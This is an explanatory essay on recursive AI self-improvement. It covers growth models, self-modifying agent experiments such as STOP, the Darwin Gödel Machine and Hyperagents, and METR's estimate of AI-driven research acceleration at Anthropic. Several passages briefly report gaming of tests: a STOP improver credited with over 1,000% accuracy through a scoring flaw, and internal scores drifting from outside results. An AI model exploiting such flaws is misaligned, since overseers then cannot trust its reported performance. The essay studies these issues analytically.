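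The prediction depends on how he measures capability. Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he uses METR's time horizon and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. From the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to more computation.

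Task length is a questionable measure of difficulty in research. Choosing a promising direction may take an experienced scientist an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a week of programming. METR's tasks also stop at 16 hours, so the calculation has to extrapolate to longer projects, which may be the last to be automated. Both problems could lead the calculation to overestimate the capability return, which would cast doubt on the finding that efficiency is the obstacle.

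Other omissions bias the prediction in the opposite direction. An AI that chose research directions better than any human would count in this model only as more efficient at one task, though many forecasts of an intelligence explosion rely on that ability. The model also never reaches full automation, so it can't describe what would happen afterwards.

### Gains that get lost on the way

An AI agent may find a good idea that nobody has the chips to test, or one that fails its evaluation or never makes it into the next model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes such losses in a single number. His reproduction number plays the part of k in Yudkowsky's reactor comparison, so improvements build on each other if it is above 1:

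reproduction number = χ × a / h

The feedback strength a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity. The fraction χ is how much of that survives the whole development process. The hardening rate h is how quickly further progress gets more difficult. (Burtsev writes h as σ, which already stands for the elasticity of substitution here.)

If a is 3 and h is 2, a company that uses half the potential gain has a reproduction number of 0.75, and small improvements fade from round to round. If it uses 80%, the number is 1.2 and the improvements build on each other. That change comes from better testing and management by the company, not from a more capable AI. People can stay in the process as long as they don't hold up too many good results.

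Burtsev's threshold agrees with the one from Jones's equation if a, χ and h are constant, the delay is zero, and capability is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. Under these assumptions, χ × a corresponds to λ and h corresponds to β, so the reproduction number equals the returns ratio.

The delay matters in the same way as in Ord's model. Each trip round the loop can multiply an extra gain by at most the reproduction number. If that number is 1.2 and the delay is six months, the gain grows by no more than 20% every six months, however much money or staff a company adds. In Burtsev's basic model, extra money and staff speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence that the loop sustains itself, and progress may look ordinary when the loop has just crossed the threshold.

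He illustrates this with invented scenarios in which capability runs from 0 today to a limit of 1. He labels 0.5 artificial general intelligence and 0.8 superintelligence, and records when capability reaches each.

| Feedback strength a | Highest reproduction number | Years to reach 0.5 | Years to reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21 | 74 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 25 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11 |
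| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

With a feedback strength of 0.5, the loop never comes close to sustaining itself, yet capability still reaches 0.8 about 22 years sooner. These dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the starting speed so that capability would reach 0.5 in 2050 without feedback, in line with expert surveys, and nobody has directly measured a or how h changes.

His model also shows that looking at one laboratory at a time can be misleading. Suppose a gain of 1 at either of two laboratories leads to a further gain of 0.7 there and 0.4 at its rival, which reads its papers and hires its staff. Neither laboratory could sustain acceleration alone, but together they can, because each gain of 1 leads to further gains totaling 1.1.

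### Ceilings and growth spurts

In Burtsev's scenarios, research gets harder without limit as capability approaches 1, so the reproduction number always ends up below the threshold. He treats this maximum capability as specific to one research approach. A new kind of model could raise it and start another burst.

A burst can also end because AI speeds up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two necessary components whose costs add together. If each accounts for half the cost and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient, and further progress depends on the component that AI can't improve. Some components also have limited room to improve. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve by a factor of two at most. Cunningham and colleagues consider such "growth spurts"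 very likely. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing a new kind of model.

Ord adds that limitations in the AI that starts an explosion could stall it well before it reaches the best possible use of neural networks or silicon chips. A system that stalled early might be far from the near-perfect rationality that people sometimes assume an intelligence explosion would produce. Different explosions could also end at different levels.

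| Assumption | Effect if it is false | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| Generation times can keep falling towards zero | No infinity at a finite date, though growth can still be very fast | Long training runs and slow chip development suggest a minimum; its size is unknown |
| Returns measured so far continue at higher levels | Acceleration may stop, or may begin after a slow start | No finite set of measurements can confirm it; trends in the returns give some indication |
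| More thinking can replace experiments | Research effort has a ceiling, which may be low or very high | Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of 2.58 or about zero, depending on what they count |
| AI becomes cheaper to run fast enough | A fixed stock of chips supplies too few AI researchers | Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 (0.45–2.52), against a threshold of 1 |
| AI learns the remaining human tasks fast enough | The tasks left to people set the pace | Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 (0.60–8.22), using task length as a stand-in for difficulty |
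| Enough of each gain reaches the next system | Improvements fade from round to round | No direct estimate of the reproduction number |
| AI improves every necessary component, and ceilings are far away | A growth spurt that ends early | Some components have known low ceilings; the overall ceiling is unknown |
| Gains in efficiency carry over to broad capability | AI research accelerates but the effects elsewhere stay limited | Plausible arguments on both sides, no settled measurement |

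## Have AI systems been shown to improve themselves repeatedly?

A test score can rise many times without any self-improvement. If a fixed program writes eighty versions of another program and keeps the best one, the score rises, but the fixed program gets no better at finding improvements. Gains can compound only if the improved system carries out the next round, and does it better than its predecessor would have. The most useful experiments therefore include a control run in which the program making the improvements never changes.

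Since 2023, several groups have built systems that edit their own improver. In nearly all of them, the language model stays frozen and the system changes only the harness around it.

### An improver that rewrites itself

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a scoring function, prompts GPT-4 for better versions of the code, and returns the version with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code, and had the resulting improver do the same. They scored each improver by the quality of the solutions it produced for a separate puzzle, in which a program has to find a hidden rule from examples that are sometimes mislabelled.

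The researchers chose the puzzle and the scoring, and GPT-4 itself did not change. Across five runs, results on new puzzles improved on average over one to three rounds. Individual runs sometimes got worse, partly because an improver that is better at fixing other code isn't necessarily better at fixing itself.

The researchers tested whether the improvement was general by using a successful improver, taken after four rounds, on five other tasks. It beat the original improver on all five, but the gains varied widely. The score rose from 21% to 75% on a type of logic puzzle, and from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations. This is evidence that the improver had got better, although the researchers had picked one of the better results to test.

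With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average score fell from round to round. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3%. The loop's success thus depended on the language model, the one component it could not change. For this reason, Zelikman and colleagues say that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement.

In the same experiment, one rewritten improver returned its answers in an unexpected format, and a flaw in the scoring code credited it with an accuracy of over 1,000%. A loop that keeps whichever version scores highest will keep versions that benefit from such flaws unless somebody notices.

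### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's machine needed a proof before each rewrite. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system consists of coding agents, each made of a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, and the code that runs it. One iteration goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
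2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The agents could change their tools and working methods, but not the model, the tests, the archive or the rule for picking parents. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test drawn from real software projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%.

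The second result is partly luck, because the highest score among many agents on a small test tends to be too high. On the full Polyglot test, the same agent scored 30.7%, still more than double the starting score of 14.2%.

Most of the changes would look familiar to a software engineer. The agents gained an editing tool that could replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and they began to make several attempts at a task and choose among them. The changes also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that the system had never used. It solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks in the first agent and 59.5% in the best one. A company that replaces its model would therefore not have to rebuild the harness from scratch.

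In one control run, the first agent made every modification. Scores rose early but soon levelled off, so letting improved agents make the modifications did help. Another control run had no archive and always built on the latest agent, so a single bad change could hold back every later agent. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their parents, and a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

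Each new agent can branch off from any earlier one, so eighty iterations do not amount to eighty successive generations. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks with two iterations running at a time, or roughly eight hours per agent, although editing a few files can take minutes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving.

They also assume that an agent that scores higher on coding tests is better at modifying itself. This is reasonable because self-modification is a coding task, but an agent can be good at fixing a described bug and poor at working out which part of itself to change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine that accounts for this by using the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants to guide its search.

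### Measuring the ability to improve

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. The Darwin Gödel Machine still had one hand-written step, which turned test records into an instruction about what to change. In the new system, the code that does tasks and the code that makes improvements form a single program that can edit all of its own code. The model stayed frozen, and the tests and the method for selecting parents also stayed fixed in the main experiments.

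This extra freedom brought no visible advantage in coding. After 80 iterations, the score on the full Polyglot test had risen from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain of about 18 points, compared with a gain of 16.5 points for the older system. The difference appeared in predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and in writing reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot while it learns to move. The table gives median scores on unseen tasks after 100 iterations.

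| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to each field | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents, improver kept fixed | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Hyperagents, complete | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the rise to 0.71 came from learning to do that. An existing reviewing agent built by people scored 0.63. The system's lead over the hand-adapted version is not statistically significant. Its main achievement was doing the customising that people had previously done for it.

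Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then measured the ability to improve separately from the ability to do tasks. They froze each improver and had it make 50 new agents for grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, a field in which it had never worked. They scored the improver by the gain from the starting agent to the best new one. The original improver's median gain was zero. Improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine also gained almost nothing, although they came from runs that had greatly raised task scores. Improvers from the hyperagent runs produced substantial gains, and a further check traced nearly all of the benefit to the improving code rather than the task code that came with it. These improvers had acquired, among other things, a memory that lasts from one round to the next and a way of tracking which changes had worked.

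This is the clearest published evidence that a system has improved its ability to improve. The starting point was low, since the original improver could not reliably get an agent to score above zero. There are also only two measurements, one before and one after. Estimating k, the size of each gain relative to the last, would require repeating the measurement over several successive generations.

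*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, a 2026 paper on automated algorithm design, counts hyperagents among "fully open-ended systems". The inventors of hyperagents, however, write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", citing the frozen models, fixed tests and limited sets of tasks.

### Improving the systems that train AI

A better harness doesn't change the underlying model. AlphaEvolve, which Google announced in 2025, has been applied to the computations and hardware that models rely on. It uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores every candidate automatically, and builds on the best ones. According to Chen and colleagues, it found faster routines for multiplying matrices, the basic operation in neural networks, as well as better scheduling for data centres and simpler circuits for AI chips. They call it the clearest existing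 example of AI output feeding back into AI development.

AlphaEvolve's gains feed back into it indirectly. A faster routine lowers the cost of training, but AlphaEvolve gets better at inventing routines only after Google uses the savings to train a more capable model and puts that model into AlphaEvolve. Engineers have since used the same method to improve how large programs are laid out in memory across whole data centres. This extends the range of the gains but doesn't show that one gain leads to a bigger one.

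A system called A-Evolve-Training comes closest to a complete loop in the July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues. It ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion parameters, over four rounds and several weeks, with no person involved. It proposed changes to the data and the training method, launched the runs, read the results and chose what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000.

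Partway through, the system's internal test score kept reaching new highs while its results on the outside test stayed flat. The system detected this and began to treat high internal scores as suspect. This was a small but useful change to its own method of improvement, because a loop that relies on a faulty measure can run for many rounds and achieve nothing. But people had set the goal and the range of permitted changes, and four rounds are too few to show a trend.

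Other systems from 2026 change the test as well as the agents. The Red Queen Gödel Machine develops its agents and their evaluators together, on the grounds that a fixed test stops being informative as the agents improve. In Escher-Loop, agents improve themselves and other agents against a changing benchmark. Changing the test removes one of the restrictions on the Darwin Gödel Machine, but someone then has to check the agents against a measure that the loop can't change.

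### What 1,250 papers add up to

Chen and colleagues separate bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside test, from open-ended self-improvement, in which it also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement. Nearly all the papers they collected study the bounded kind. Across these papers, improvement was strongest where the test was hardest to fool. It was strongest with proof checkers, followed by running the code, then other AI models acting as judges, and last a model's confidence in its own answer. They present this as a pattern they noticed, not a measured law.

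In one experiment, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside check, and the amount of new information per round fell by 55%. Adding a single verification step in the third round restarted their progress. In another experiment, developers compared written procedures that agents load for particular jobs. Procedures written by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models gave no measurable benefit.

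Repeated training can fail even with a good test. When one researcher repeatedly trained a model on programming problems with a reliable pass-or-fail signal, its success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero.

Some apparent self-improvement comes from extra computation. In one comparison of 34 set-ups in which models revised their answers, voted on them or debated them, the largest gain was 7.1 points, and it took about twenty times as much computation. Chen and colleagues conclude that much of the progress in self-modifying agents comes from better engineering rather than recursion. They suggest that mature systems may resemble a growing toolbox of tested procedures attached to a model whose own ability rises much more slowly. The Darwin Gödel Machine's list of changes looks much like such a toolbox, whereas A-Evolve-Training changed the model itself.

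### From engineering to research

The growth models discussed earlier require AI that can do research, and editing a harness is only a small part of research. Anthropic tests another part by asking its models to speed up code that trains an AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

That is a very large change in eleven months, on work that matters directly for algorithmic efficiency. But Anthropic built both models with its own staff and chips. The comparison shows that better AI does better research engineering. It doesn't show how much of the progress from one model to the next was due to AI. A 52-fold gain on a test program also wouldn't carry over to a company's real training runs if engineers had already removed most of the waste from them.

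Open-ended research is harder to measure than speed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the projects rejected both results.

Chen and colleagues describe a test, ResearchArena, that supports the same conclusion with more evidence than these two cases. Coding agents carried out whole research projects and wrote them up. Automated reviewers who saw only the manuscripts rated the best agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Reviews that also covered the underlying work were less favourable. In a separate test, twelve leading models judged 1,099 research proposals and consistently overestimated their soundness.

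The weak point in the feedback loop is therefore deciding what to try and whether a result is valid. How much this weakness slows the loop depends on how often those decisions arise.

### "Exactly zero instances"

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, writes that no system has shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement in the sixty years since Good proposed the idea. He says that in every experiment, modest gains levelled off after one or two cycles. He adds that people came up with every major advance in model design between 2023 and 2025, and still define what the systems search through and what counts as success.

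His description of the experiments was already wrong when he published it in November 2025. The Darwin Gödel Machine had appeared that May, and its score more than doubled over 80 iterations. His example of levelling off is OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, whose answers stop improving after a few extra steps of reasoning. But a model doesn't change itself by thinking longer about one answer, so this is weak evidence about systems that do change themselves.

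The sixty-year record is also weak evidence, because hardly anyone could run the experiment before language models could write usable code. The relevant record therefore begins around 2023.

El Louadi also argues from costs. He reports that yearly spending on AI research and development grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Rising costs are a serious argument against an intelligence explosion, but this comparison supports that argument poorly, because gains on a test with a maximum of 100% have to shrink as scores approach the top, however much the models improve.

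His point about human control has held up much better. People chose the goal in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the hyperagent experiments and A-Evolve-Training. Nobody has yet shown, using an outside measure, that improvement lasts in a 2026 system that alters its own test. His sentence therefore still holds as a claim about all three properties together, but some systems have shown individual properties. A-Evolve-Training ran for weeks without human intervention, which is autonomous by any ordinary standard, and the hyperagents improved the process they use to improve themselves.

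An intelligence explosion doesn't require a system to be open-ended in this sense, so the combined claim is also less reassuring than it sounds. In the model built on Jones's equation, AI only has to keep raising algorithmic efficiency, a goal that people can define once and measure from outside throughout. A loop with a fixed objective could still accelerate if each efficiency gain made the next come sooner. None of the published demonstrations has run long enough, or measured the right quantity often enough, to show whether that happens.

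## Is AI already speeding up AI research inside companies?

Inside AI companies, people and models work together on the next model, and outsiders see little of this work beyond a few published numbers, which measure different things. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast that month as before.

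The polls asked about uplift, the factor by which AI raises the output of a researcher or engineer on their own work. METR was estimating research acceleration, the factor by which the overall rate of AI progress rises. Research acceleration can be far smaller than uplift. For example, if AI cuts the time needed to set up an experiment from two days to half a day, but the training run that follows still takes two weeks, a researcher sets up experiments four times as fast but gets each result only about 9% sooner. She can prepare more experiments while she waits, but can run them only if the company has enough chips.

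Companies also report code volume, the amount of code people merge into the company's shared software. It is easy to count but hard to interpret, because AI may write twice as many lines to do the same job, or write programs that nobody needed.

### A trial of uplift

A randomised trial can measure uplift directly. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes one that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years. Each developer listed real tasks, from bug fixes to new features, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. When they could use it, most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

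The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to speed them up by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by 20%. Quentin Anthony, who took part, compared the tools to a button with a 1% chance of solving the whole problem at once. He said pressing it over and over was much more fun than the gruelling alternative.

The developers also wrote more code per task with AI, even though the work slowed down. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) reports that, among the ten who did tasks both with and without AI, the finished AI tasks added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines.

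The trial covered 16 people using models that are now well out of date, on projects they knew unusually well, so it can't show how much current models help. By February 2026, METR (2026) had collected new data suggesting that newer models do speed developers up.

By then, according to Kwa, METR could no longer run a proper randomised trial because developers so strongly preferred working with AI. If the people or tasks that gain most from AI never enter the group working without it, the comparison underestimates the gain. METR also surveyed engineers and researchers, who estimated their own uplift at around 2x. That estimate calls for caution, because participants in the 2025 trial were wrong even about the direction of the effect. But those developers had little experience with the tools. Kwa thinks this explains part of their error and doesn't apply to staff at an AI company.

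### What the companies count

Anthropic's June 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*, reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent at most before February 2025. It also reports that each contributor merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

Anthropic calls the second figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures quantity, not quality. It also says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one motive for padding.

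The 80% share is even harder to convert into a speedup. If people typed as much code as before and Claude wrote the rest, the company would be producing five times as much code. If the total had not changed, people would be typing a fifth as much and spending the time saved on directing and reviewing Claude, or on something else.

Anthropic also surveys its staff about productivity. The June essay draws on a survey of 130 employees, and Kwa cites a March 2026 company survey in which the median answer was that AI had multiplied output by 4. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the level of detail of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

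In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so any tendency of Claude to overrate or underrate its own role biases the index. A rising share also doesn't necessarily mean faster research. If Claude took on a quarter of the work and did it as fast as people had, the pace would change only through whatever the freed staff did instead.

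thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's automation data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already does, which seems doubtful because a company would probably hand over the easiest work first.

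OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. How much time the system saves depends on how long those interventions take. Readers can't derive a rate of progress from OpenAI's claim, which is about what the system can do.

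### From code volume to uplift

Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about uplift. He used a standard model from economics in which a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else they do, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

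This formula sets the elasticity of substitution between code and other work at 1. (Whitfill and Wu estimated a different elasticity, between labour and computation.) Nobody knows the true value, so Kwa tried others, assuming that researchers divide their time to get the most research done.

| Elasticity between code and other work | How many times faster AI must make coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
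|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The estimated uplift barely depends on how easily code can replace other research work. If extra code is of little use without extra thinking, researchers shift their time away from coding. An eightfold rise in code then implies that AI made coding enormously faster, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest speed-up is enough to produce that much code. The two effects cancel almost exactly when code volume has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to 8.

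The eightfold rise also rules out the extreme case in which each piece of code is useless without a matching amount of other work. In that case, researchers could do at most twice as much of either, even if AI wrote code instantly.

Kwa then dropped the assumption that AI speeds up all coding equally. It probably helps most with code where mistakes do little harm. In one of his cases, half of the coding time before AI went into this low-stakes code. AI made writing it about 23 times faster and writing high-stakes code only 2.8 times faster, which gave an uplift of 2.5. Across the cases he considers plausible, the uplift was between 2.3 and 2.7.

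These estimates hold only if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In the 2025 trial, the central estimate was that AI made code 1.83 times as long. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase becomes 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. People also write code they don't strictly need. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming all the dependencies between tasks in a project and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Some people may also code more than they should because it has become fun.

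Kwa's colleague Nate Rush gives these problems more weight. He suggests that AI code may be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it may be nearly worthless, which would leave around 2.5 times as much real code. He says that at that point "the argument falls apart." Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also distrusts drawing so much from a single metric, although he finds a twofold uplift plausible.

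Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, counting only AI's help with code. He presents it as his opinion, and Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, his simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. The uplift remains well above 1 even after Rush's discounts, and the remaining dispute is whether it is closer to 1.5 or 3.

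To get from uplift to research acceleration, Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research acceleration = uplift^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of 3.5. This may explain why Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report it published about the model in April 2026, that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling the company's pace of progress. That statement could be true even if Anthropic's researchers were more than twice as productive by then. The exponents are a rough judgement, though, and they give each input a fixed weight, while the true weights may change as labour becomes abundant.

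### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates research acceleration from the company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code volume and spending on AI agents. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

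METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic decided which evidence could be made public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range reflects their judgement rather than a calculation, although thezvi labels it a confidence interval.

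METR had not expected this result. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's summary on uncutnews.ch, explains why METR found a marked acceleration surprising. Research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so a faster pace would probably need a notable increase in some other input. thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. These expectations make it less likely that METR found an acceleration because it was looking for one.

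### How much faster the scores rose

METR's main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models matter a great deal in judging whether the trend in scores has changed, including three that METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training these three between July and October 2026. thezvi concedes that someone who looks only at released models can argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise followed the old trend. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the newer models made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump.

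Anthropic's own published estimates were lower. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. In Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says the gap between 1.7 and 1.9 arose because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The 1.5 figure is a minimum, so it doesn't conflict with the other two.

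The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions used to build the index. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

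METR also repeated the calculation with models from all developers, and the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The first explanation would matter more, because the result is a ratio that depends on the baseline as much as on recent progress. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the index rose by 19 points in the past year. If it had been rising by 10 points a year before that, progress is now 1.9 times as fast. If the true earlier rate was 13.5 points a year, progress is only 1.4 times as fast, even though the past year's models are the same.

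"Twice as fast" here means twice as many index points a year, so the result depends on how the index is scaled. The points come largely from tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR is unsure how far the acceleration carries over to broader or vaguer work. The benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes the newest models harder to tell apart.

### Finding the cause without a control group

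METR could not compare Anthropic with an identical company that did not use AI, so it had to look for other causes of the faster progress and judge how much of it they could explain.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Kwa says that compute is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's rule multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year with no help from AI. But compute was also growing before October 2025, so it could explain the acceleration only if its own growth had sped up. METR's finding does not cover chips for experiments or staff, which are separate inputs. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speed-up.

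METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025 and that AI's part has grown since. By October 2026, it attributes most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share.

If Anthropic's pace of improving its models doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one. AI would therefore have multiplied the pace by about 1.7, close to the 1.8 that Kwa derived from code volume for the spring. The agreement is mildly encouraging, but the 1.7 depends on a guess about AI's share of the increase and the 1.8 on a guess about the exponents. If the pace rose to only 1.3 times the old one, the same 80% share would mean that AI added about a quarter to the old pace.

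In the interviews, one researcher recalled that coding up a single idea could once take a day or two, so some experiments never got run. Brinsa reports that the staff try far more ideas with AI. This could raise the rate of discovery, provided that some of the extra ideas are good and the company has enough chips to test them.

The informal polls add much less. Anthropic's staff voted by emoji reaction in Slack, and METR treated the results as very weak evidence. They are still useful as a check, because by Greenblatt's rule an uplift of 12 would make research about 3.9 times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range. Either the staff overestimate their uplift, as the developers did in 2025, or extra labour does less for progress than the rule implies. The average had also doubled since a similar question about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That rise would still be real if people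 overestimate by a constant factor, but nobody has shown that they do.

Ruling out other causes gives weaker evidence than an experiment. It works only if METR thought of every serious cause, and causes that grew over the same months as AI use, as hiring may have, are hard to separate from it. The evidence that AI contributes a good deal seems strong to me only because several imperfect sources agree, and the 80% figure is a considered guess.

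### Help from AI, not research by AI

AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

The loop that METR measured therefore still depends on people at every important step. It fits the loosest definition of recursive self-improvement but not Anthropic's, which requires a system to develop its own successor autonomously. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts such a system less than a year away, but a single change of pace, measured over one year at one company, is very little data to extrapolate from.

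METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of a significant one in algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments, or data. It has low confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Even if a company has no bottlenecks for a year, each round of research can yield less than the last, so a doubled pace may not sustain itself.

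METR lists reasons its estimate of the acceleration could be too low or too high. The true figure could be higher because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, because automating more research tasks would speed up progress again, and because the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects. It could be lower if METR has given too little weight to causes other than AI, to the index's focus on checkable tasks, or to reasons Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

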